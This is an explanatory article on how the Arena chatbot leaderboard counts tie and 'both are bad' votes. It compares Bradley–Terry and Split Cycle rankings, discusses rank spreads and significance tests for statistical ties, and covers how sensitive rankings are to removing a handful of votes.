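Researchers who use Arena's published votes have counted ties differently. Moondra and colleagues left out "both are bad" votes and counted ordinary ties as half-wins. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database entry covering 128,287 comparisons, records an ordinary tie as 0.5 but "both are bad" as 0, the same value as a loss. A 0 for both models would make sense as a grade for each answer, but Bradley–Terry cannot use it that way because its formula always treats one model's loss as the other's win.

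The natural place to report "both are bad" votes is outside the ranking, because a ranking shows only which model people preferred, not how good the answers were. Two models could split their decisive votes evenly whether 5% or 50% of people disliked both answers. A site could leave "both are bad" votes out of the fit and publish how often each model's battles ended in one. That share would need some adjustment for prompt difficulty and opponent strength.

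### How Arena counts the votes now

According to Arena's April 2026 policy, its ranking code is the Arena-Rank package. The sample program in LMArena's announcement of the package loads a public set of battles and passes the two models' names and the "winner" column to the Bradley–Terry fit without removing ties or "both are bad" votes.

The package must therefore either give these outcomes a value or drop them. Neither the announcement nor LMArena's project page for the package states which it does. In December 2023, LMSYS described counting a tie as half a win for each model, but that doesn't establish how the current package treats either kind of vote. A one-line table in the documentation could show the values it uses.

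Since May 2026, Arena's leaderboard has combined battles that allow ties with battles drawn from ordinary chats, which supply only decisive votes because the site ignores skips.

If Arena counts ties as half-wins, combining ordinary and chat battles affects the size of the rating gaps between models. Suppose 60% of people with a preference choose A over B. In ordinary battles with 35% ties, A scores 56.5%, a lead of about 45 rating points. In chat battles, if everyone without a preference skips, A scores 60% and leads by about 70 points. A pair that meets mostly in chat battles would therefore seem further apart than an identical pair that meets mostly in ordinary ones. Models retired before March 2026 have no chat battles, so the mix differs between old and new models.

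Some visitors without a preference may pick an answer at random instead of skipping. On average, their votes have the same effect as half-wins, but they add noise. If 100 visitors do this, the margin between the two models typically shifts by about ten votes either way.

The prompts also differ. Arena reports that chat battles tend to have longer and harder prompts, with more coding and more detailed instructions. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that very easy prompts produce the most ties, so some of these battles might have produced a winner anyway. The tie rate in ordinary battles on similar prompts would give a rough idea of how many ties the skips hide.

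### Why ties don't change a margin

Split Cycle seems to avoid all these choices because it needs only margins, which can be calculated without setting how much of a win a tie is worth. If A leads B by 60 votes to 40, the margin is 20, and adding 100 "tie" or "both are bad" votes doesn't change it.

The axiom of Neutral Indifference supports this. It requires that adding a voter who ties all the candidates must not change the result. When only two models are running, a tie vote is such a ballot, so the axiom implies that the 100 ties cannot affect who wins.

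Neutral Indifference gives less support for discarding tie votes when there are more than two models. An arena visitor who cannot choose between A and B has given no opinion about C. Treating the vote as a ballot that ties all three leaves every margin unchanged, but it assumes the visitor ranks C equal to A and B. If the same person had ranked A and B equal and both above C, the ballot would have added one vote to A's margin over C and one to B's, and Neutral Indifference would not justify discarding it.

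The axiom doesn't count against half-wins either. A ballot that ties all the models gives each of them half a win against every other, so all their totals rise equally. If every pair has the same number of battles, the Bradley–Terry scores move closer together but the order stays the same. Both methods can therefore keep the same order when a voter who is indifferent among all the models is added. They can differ when tie votes fall mostly on certain pairs, which the axiom doesn't address.

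### How ties return

Raw margins are unsuitable for an arena because they depend on how often the site pairs two models. A site that uses Split Cycle therefore has to put the victories on a common scale, and it must decide whether tie votes count towards that scale. Suppose three models meet in pairs, with 1,000 battles per pair:

| Victory | Votes | Ties | Margin ÷ all battles | Share of decisive votes |
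|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 300–100 | 600 | 20% | 75% |
| B over C | 620–380 | 0 | 24% | 62% |
| C over A | 610–390 | 0 | 22% | 61% |

The three victories form a cycle. If the site divides each margin by all the battles, A's victory over B is the weakest, so Split Cycle discards it and B is the only undefeated model. If the site uses shares of decisive votes, C's victory over A is the weakest, so A is the only undefeated model. Counting ties as half-wins also selects B, because the resulting win rates of 60%, 62% and 61% put the victories in the same order as the margins divided by all battles.

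The Bradley–Terry winner also depends on how ties are counted. With half-wins, B has 1,020 wins, while A and C have 990 each, so B comes first. Davidson's model gives the same order. If the site drops the ties and gives all three pairs equal weight, A's two win rates add up to 1.14, C's to 0.99 and B's to 0.87, so A comes first and B last.

That result also depends on whether Arena sets its weights before or after dropping ties. Arena gives less weight to battles from frequently sampled pairs. If it counted the 1,000 battles per pair before dropping the ties, the weights would be equal, and the 400 decisive votes between A and B would have less influence than the 1,000 votes on each of the other pairs. B would then remain first, about 12 points ahead of A. Multiplying all the votes by 100 would not change any of these outcomes, so they are not caused by having too few votes.

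Dividing by all battles is closer to the election that Split Cycle was designed for, though neither scale is right for every purpose. If 1,000 voters took part in every contest and 600 of them tied A and B, the margins would be 200, 240 and 220. Split Cycle would then discard A's win over B and choose B, because overruling that win goes against the smallest net number of voters. Dividing by decisive votes alone is easier to defend when ties come mainly from easy prompts that happened to fall on one pair, because such ties are weak evidence of how people would judge the same models on other prompts.

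Dividing by all battles works only if the site records indifference in the same way for every pair. Suppose the votes between A and B had come from Arena's chat battles, and the 600 people without a preference had skipped. The site would have recorded only 400 battles, A's margin would be 50% of them, and Split Cycle would choose A instead of B. If those 600 people had chosen at random instead, A would have led by about 600 to 400, and B would probably still have won. These cases differ only in what people did when they had no preference. A site that uses this scale should therefore offer a tie button in every battle. Counting skips as ties would be a poor substitute, since people also skip because they are in a hurry or haven't read the answers.

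## When should a leaderboard show two models as tied?

When a leaderboard shows two models as tied, they are usually statistically tied, meaning the votes don't establish which one people prefer. Arena has changed how it shows such ties, and the method affects how many models appear to share first place.

### Raw rank and rank spread

Arena used to give shared ranks. A model's rank was one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lay wholly above its own, so several models could be first. LMArena replaced this system in a post that Arena (2026) dates to 14 November 2025. Each model now has a raw rank, which is its place when the models are sorted by score, and no two models share one. Ties appear only in the rank spread, which runs between two numbers:

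best rank of M = 1 + the number of models whose lower endpoint is above M's upper endpoint

worst rank of M = 1 + the number of other models whose upper endpoint is above M's lower endpoint.

The published formula omits the word "other", but LMArena's worked example counts only other models. Three invented intervals show how the formulas work:

| Model | Interval | Best rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
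| A | 1490–1500 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 1475–1495 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1470–1480 | 2 | 3 |

The old shared rank was the same as the best rank, so it favoured models with wide intervals. A newcomer with a score of 1470 and an interval of 1444–1496 would have shared first place with A and C. B would have ranked below it despite scoring 1475, only because the newcomer had fewer votes. The rank spread corrects this by also showing how low the newcomer could rank. Arena's changelog records no further change to the rule up to 26 October 2026.

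### Why overlapping spreads are a poor test

LMArena adds that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. Under this rule, A and B tie because either could be second, even though A's whole interval is above B's. If all three true scores lie within their intervals, the only possible orders are A, C, B; C, A, B; and A, B, C. Each model is second in one of these orders, but A is ahead of B in all three.

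The same thing happens on the real leaderboard. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site, gives these scores for 16 to 22 November 2026:

| Raw rank | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 |

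Carbon's interval overlaps those of Argon and Neon, so Carbon could rank as low as third. Claude Opus 5.5 could rank as high as third, because only Carbon and Argon are clearly above it. Their rank spreads therefore overlap, and they tie under the rule even though five points separate their intervals. On these rounded figures, Carbon ties with all nine other models in the top ten, although its interval overlaps only two of theirs.

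Comparing the score intervals directly would avoid this mistake, but it cannot produce a column of shared ranks. In the invented example, A's interval overlaps C's and C's overlaps B's, but A's does not overlap B's. Statistical ties are therefore not transitive, so giving each tied pair the same rank would also show A and B as tied.

The rule based on rank spreads isn't transitive either. Suppose a fourth model, D, has an interval of 1460–1472. Its spread is 3–4, and B's becomes 2–4. B then ties with both A and D, but A does not tie with D.

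### Testing the difference

Two scores can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. If both scores have a standard error of σ, their intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 2 × 1.96σ, or 3.92σ. But if the errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of √2 × σ, so a gap of 2.77σ is already significant at the 5% level.

In the sample output that LMArena published with its ranking package, the March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1097.9, with an interval of 1082.0 to 1113.8, and OpenAI's o3 scored 1079.4, with an interval of 1072.9 to 1085.9. The intervals overlap by about four points, but the scores differ by 18.5 points, which is 2.1 standard errors. The standard error of the difference is 8.8, the square root of the sum of the two variances, 65.7 and 11.1. This calculation treats the errors as independent, which is only approximately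 true of scores from a single fit. The fit also estimates how the errors vary together, so a site could use the exact standard error instead.

Showing two models as tied whenever their confidence intervals overlap is a cautious rule, and the caution has some value when a reader scans a whole table. Fifty equally good models form 1,225 pairs, and a 5% test on each pair would wrongly separate about 61 of them. The overlap rule would wrongly separate about seven, if all the scores were equally precise and independent.

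It is better to correct explicitly for the number of comparisons, as Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) do in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*. They test every pair of models, requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows, and use the results to build a rank interval for each model. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models significantly better than it, and its worst rank is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse than it.

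The strength of evidence needed depends on the claim. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) distinguishes between an interval for one model's rank and a set of intervals for every model's rank that must all be correct together. With 50 models, the first involves 49 comparisons and the second 1,225. If a site divides a 5% error rate equally among the comparisons, a gap must exceed 3.3 standard errors for the first and 4.1 for the second.

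The result also depends on what the site treats as one independent observation. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, each model had a single possible rank. When they instead treated the subjects as a sample from a wider range, the intervals overlapped, and any of three models could be fourth. An arena must similarly choose whether to treat votes or voters as the independent observations. If it treats one person's many votes as independent, its intervals will be too narrow.

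### Two votes out of 57,477

A lead can also depend on a handful of votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) fitted the Bradley–Terry model to 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes and looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change which model ranked first. Removing two votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview past GPT-4-0125-preview into first place, and removing three changed the top five.

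The method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes and refits the scores. The refit confirms every change the method reports, but the method can miss other changes.

In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have the most influence because a battle affects the scores in proportion to the gap between the result and the prediction. If a model has a predicted 90% chance of winning, a loss affects the scores nine times as much as a win.

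Other rankings needed larger deletions to change the leader. On Vision Arena, where models answer questions about images, it took removing 28 of 29,845 votes. On MT-bench, where experts compared answers to 80 prepared questions, it took removing 92 of 3,355. Huang and colleagues suggest that the experts and the careful questions made MT-bench more robust, but it also had only six models, so there were fewer close rivals.

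A few votes can still change shared ranks, because any definition of a tie needs a cut-off and those votes can move a model across it. Under Arena's old interval-based ranks, deleting 29 of the 57,477 votes brought another model into the group in first place.

This sensitivity is different from sampling error. A confidence interval describes how much a score would vary if chance had produced a different set of votes. Huang and colleagues chose the votes whose removal would change the ranking most. When they instead removed 1% of the votes at random, about 575 votes, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials, and when they removed 0.1%, it stayed the same in 97% of trials.

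Two models are enough to show why the measures differ:

| Votes for A and B | A's lead in standard errors | Votes for A to remove before B leads |
|---|---|---|
| 5,020–4,980 | 0.4 | 41 (0.4%) |
| 502,000–498,000 | 4.0 | 4,001 (0.4%) |

The first result is a statistical tie. The second is strong evidence that slightly more people prefer A, even though removing the same share of votes would reverse the order. So a site should not declare a tie just because removing a small, carefully chosen set of votes changes the order. This check is more useful for finding votes to inspect, such as careless or automated ones.

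Split Cycle is sensitive to different votes. A loss to the 43rd-ranked model doesn't change the head-to-head result between the two GPT-4 versions, so it could affect whether one defeats the other only through a majority cycle. But that head-to-head result depends on fewer votes, and if the margin is one, deleting one of the winner's votes removes the victory.

### Ties that more votes cannot break

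Split Cycle can leave two models tied even when the votes clearly establish which one people prefer. In the earlier four-model example, A beat B by 510 to 490, but a cycle cancelled that victory and left both undefeated. With 100,000 votes per pair in the same proportions, A would lead B by 51,000 to 49,000, or more than six standard errors, and every other victory would be even more secure. Both models would still be undefeated, because the tie comes from a conflict between majorities.

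Models in a perfectly balanced cycle are also tied, however many votes there are, but the margins in a sample would rarely be exactly equal. If each model in a three-model cycle had a true win rate of 55% against the next, one observed margin would usually be the smallest by chance, and Split Cycle would produce a single winner. A new sample could easily produce a different winner, so the rule can also show a clear result when the models are statistically tied.

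Extra votes affect the two kinds of tie differently. Split Cycle satisfies Homogeneity, which means that doubling every vote doubles all the margins but doesn't change the result. Statistical evidence should grow with the number of independent votes. A lead of 520 to 480 is 1.3 standard errors, while a lead of 2,080 to 1,920, the same proportion with four times the votes, is 2.5. With a 5% test, a site would call the first result a tie and the second a lead.

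Copying the vote file adds no evidence, but a rule that receives only vote totals cannot distinguish copies from new votes. It therefore can't satisfy Homogeneity and also require statistical evidence. Requiring such evidence also violates Coherent Defeat, under which even a one-vote victory counts when there is no cycle. So the theorem that singles out Split Cycle does not cover a version with a significance test.

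### Two ways to add uncertainty to Split Cycle

The following two procedures are constructions for illustration, not published methods.

**Keep only established victories.** A site could ignore every victory that might easily be due to chance. It matters whether it does so before or after resolving the cycles. Suppose that the site measures strength by win rate and has these results:

| Victory | Votes | Win rate | Lead in standard errors |
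|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 5,500–4,500 | 55% | 10.0 |
| C over A | 580–420 | 58% | 5.1 |
| B over C | 30–20 | 60% | 1.4 |

If the site removes B's doubtful victory over C first, no cycle remains. A still defeats B and C still defeats A, so C is the only winner. If the site runs Split Cycle first, the rule discards A's victory over B because its 55% win rate is the lowest in the cycle. Removing the doubtful victory afterwards leaves only C's victory over A, so B and C are both undefeated.

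The second order is safer. In the first, B is no longer protected from defeat by A because the site collected too few votes between B and C. In the second, doubtful victories can still cancel a defeat but cannot count as defeats themselves. The remaining defeats are a subset of Split Cycle's, so they contain no cycle and at least one model is always undefeated. When every pair has the same number of votes and strength is measured by margin, both orders give the same result.

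This procedure favors new models. Arena requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it joins the leaderboard. If those votes are spread evenly over 50 opponents, each pairing has 20 votes, and a lead must be at least 15 to 5 to be significant at the 5% level. A new model could lose to every rival by 14 to 6 and still have no established defeat. The site would have to mark it as insufficiently tested instead of listing it with the winners.

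To resample the votes, a computer randomly draws as many battles for each pair of models as the site recorded for that pair, allowing repeats. It runs Split Cycle on the new totals, repeats the process thousands of times and reports how often each model is undefeated.

In the earlier cycle, A beat B by 600 to 400, B beat C by 550 to 450, and C beat A by 520 to 480. A would be undefeated in about 91% of the resamples, C in about 9%, and B in almost none. The votes don't establish whether people prefer A to C, but A is still a fairly secure winner because when C still beats A in a resample, that win is usually still the weakest in the cycle.

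In the four-model example with 100,000 votes per pair, A and B would both be undefeated in almost every resample. Two figures near 100% indicate a tie that comes from a cycle. With only two models and A leading 520 to 480, A would be undefeated in about 90% of resamples and B in about 11%. (The total exceeds 100% because both are undefeated when the resampled votes split evenly.) More votes in the same proportions would push B's figure towards zero.

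These percentages are not the probability that a model is the best. They are also unreliable for pairs with very few votes. If a model won its only battle against another, every resample would repeat that win and make it look certain. If some people voted many times, the computer should resample voters instead of individual battles.

### Too close to call, or too close to matter

"Tied" can mean that the votes don't settle the order or that any difference is too small to matter. A leaderboard should distinguish the two. Neuhof and Benjamini set an indifference margin, the smallest difference that matters in practice, and test whether one model leads by more than that. In one of their examples, the margin is two percentage points of accuracy.

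On Arena, a site might decide that a preference of 52% to 48% doesn't matter, which corresponds to about 14 points. It could then call two models practically equal if the whole 95% interval for their difference is within 14 points of zero. The next table applies this idea to IT之家's figures, again treating the errors as independent:

| Pair | Gap in points | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
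| Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 6 to 22 | Argon is ahead |
| Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon | 7 | −4 to 18 | Undecided |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | −4 to 6 | Practically equal |

More votes would help with Carbon and Argon but would hardly matter for the last pair, Claude Fable 5, which ranks sixth, and Claude Opus 4.6, which ranks eighth. Fable costs twice as much per word, so a reader who looks only at the raw ranks might pay double for a difference that voters barely notice, if it exists at all.

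Arena's intervals also narrow as votes accumulate, so eventually almost any difference would count as significant. An indifference margin keeps a trivial lead from looking important just because the site has millions of votes.

### What to show, and when to break a tie

No single column serves every reader:

| Display | Useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unique ranks | Choosing one model when nothing else matters | A one-place lead looks established |
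| Shared ranks | Making a shortlist | Statistical ties are not transitive |
| Tiers | Seeing the broad pattern | Models on either side of a boundary may be tied |
| Score intervals or rank spreads | Seeing how uncertain each position is | Overlap is a poor test for a particular pair |
| Pairwise results | Choosing between two models | Fifty models need 1,225 of them |

Someone choosing between two models needs the pairwise result most. A site could keep its sorted list with intervals and let readers select any two models to see the estimated gap, its uncertainty and their direct votes. The site would then not have to force intransitive ties into shared ranks. Tiers work better as a summary, whether they come from score intervals or Split Cycle's defeats, if the site explains what a boundary between tiers means.

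Breaking a tie is justified when someone has to choose one model. If price, speed and everything else are equal, the higher score is a sensible guide even without a significant lead. Carbon leads Argon by 1.2 standard errors. If all gaps were equally likely beforehand, Carbon would have about an 89% chance of being truly ahead. That is good enough for a choice that is easy to reverse, but weak support for announcing that Carbon is the best model in the world.

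Cost or performance on the reader's own tasks is usually a better tiebreaker than a few rating points. This is especially true when the tie comes from a cycle, because more votes of the same kind won't settle it. Votes on the kind of prompt the reader cares about might settle it, since a cycle in the overall results can disappear within a single category.

A site that must name one winner, for example to award a prize, should publish its tiebreaker before it counts the votes. Otherwise it could choose one that favours a particular company.
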